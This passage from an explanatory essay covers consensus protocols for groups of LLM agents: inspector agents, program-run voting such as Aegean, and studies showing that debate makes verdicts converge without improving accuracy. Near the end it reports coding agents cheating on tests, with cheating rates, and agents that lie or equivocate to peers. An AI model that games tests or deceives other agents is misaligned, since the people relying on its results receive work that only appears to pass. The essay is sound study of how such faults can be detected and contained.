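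The researchers recovered most of the loss by telling every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. In one chain, a faulty coder had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two changes together brought it back to 75.0. But the inspector was honest and could rewrite every message, so the group would have no protection if an attacker controlled it. Classical protocols avoid giving any one member such power, which is why they need so many members.

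### Running the protocol in ordinary code

The best reply to these failures is that an ordinary program can run the protocol instead of the model. The program can send the messages, check signatures, keep time and count votes. It calls the model only for a judgement, such as whether a change is safe, and records the answer. An agent built this way cannot miss a vote, vote twice or stop too early. In the number game, the program could do the whole job. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, a program does the filtering but the model still picks each number, and even this partial change was enough to bring agreement close to 100%.

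*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Aegean, a system built on this principle. A coordinating program collects answers, shows them to the agents for revision, and counts how many agree. Agents can change their minds during this process. In one example, two agents answer 17 and one answers 13, but after reading one another's reasoning, most of them switch to the correct answer, 13. In a test on general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 of 100 answers after an exchange. The overlap argument behind quorums depends on honest agents keeping their votes, so Aegean accepts an answer only after agreement on it has lasted. Ruan and colleagues assume that faulty agents simply stop, so their guarantees do not cover agents that lie.

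If each agent's program is sound, a corrupted model can still give a bad judgement, but the program sends everyone the same judgement. Such an agent counts towards s instead of a in the formula for mixed faults. Seven agents agreeing on a number by trimming can therefore tolerate three corrupted models, but only two machines that equivocate. Tolerating one fully compromised machine and one corrupted model behind a sound program requires n > 3 + 2, or at least six agents.

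If everyone trusts a single program, the operator can go further and let it collect all the votes. Equivocation is then impossible, and the group needs no Byzantine agreement protocol. The one-third bound matters again when several organisations run the agents and none will let another count the votes. Each organisation then runs its own copy of the program, and a dishonest organisation can alter its copy.

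### Judging before talking

Even when the program is sound, one agent's message can change another agent's judgement. Collecting every judgement before any agent sees the others keeps a cheat or a persuasive mistake from spreading in time to affect the vote.

Several experiments show how much independence agents lose when they talk before voting. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions on which they had initially disagreed. After 12 rounds, the three copies counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered the questions alone for as many rounds. In three-round debates, accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than in a vote on the first answers. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common in these debates than among copies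 that reflected alone.

The agents' explanations also reveal little about why they changed their minds. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. In 49% to 65% of the cases where an agent later changed its answer, it had settled on the new one before writing any reasoning.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) found a similar loss among seven different models that judged whether programs were correct. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. In the blind vote before the debate, the panel was right on 65% of the programs that split it four to three and on 86% of the others. An operator could have sent those close cases for further checks, but after three rounds of debate every wrong verdict was unanimous.

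Unanimity also rose when Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them any other verdict. The rise was 80% as large as in the debate, so peers were not the only cause. Batra and colleagues found much less convergence among agents that reflected alone, so how much of the effect comes from peers seems to depend on the set-up. Either way, an operator should record each judge's first verdict. Shu could track only 291 of the 600 programs through every round, because at least one judge gave an unreadable answer on each of the others. The excluded programs were more often contested.

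Two other studies found similar results. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that in most of its statistically significant comparisons, agents that talked to peers did no better than agents that corrected their own work alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of models that had to reach a consensus were less accurate than panels that combined separate judgements.

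A drawback of blind voting is that it keeps weak agents from learning from strong ones. In Ruan and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43% to 79% on general-knowledge questions after an exchange, presumably because it had read better answers. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point. An operator can keep much of this benefit by recording a blind vote first, then holding a discussion and treating the later answers as revisions, not as new evidence.

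Agents that judge separately can still make the same errors. Even without contact, Batra and colleagues' copies together counted for about two independent votes at most, and epistemic faults from a shared source can spread without conversation. A program can also carry out a bad rule perfectly, as Xu, Ounis and colleagues' program did with the tie-break that let an honest minority win.

Agents that write software together need to see each other's code so they can extend it. Vaid recommends that the system accept their code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before anyone accepts a cheat. In one experiment, after an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Hu and colleagues found that code review also reduced how many cheats teams delivered, although the reviewing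 agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.
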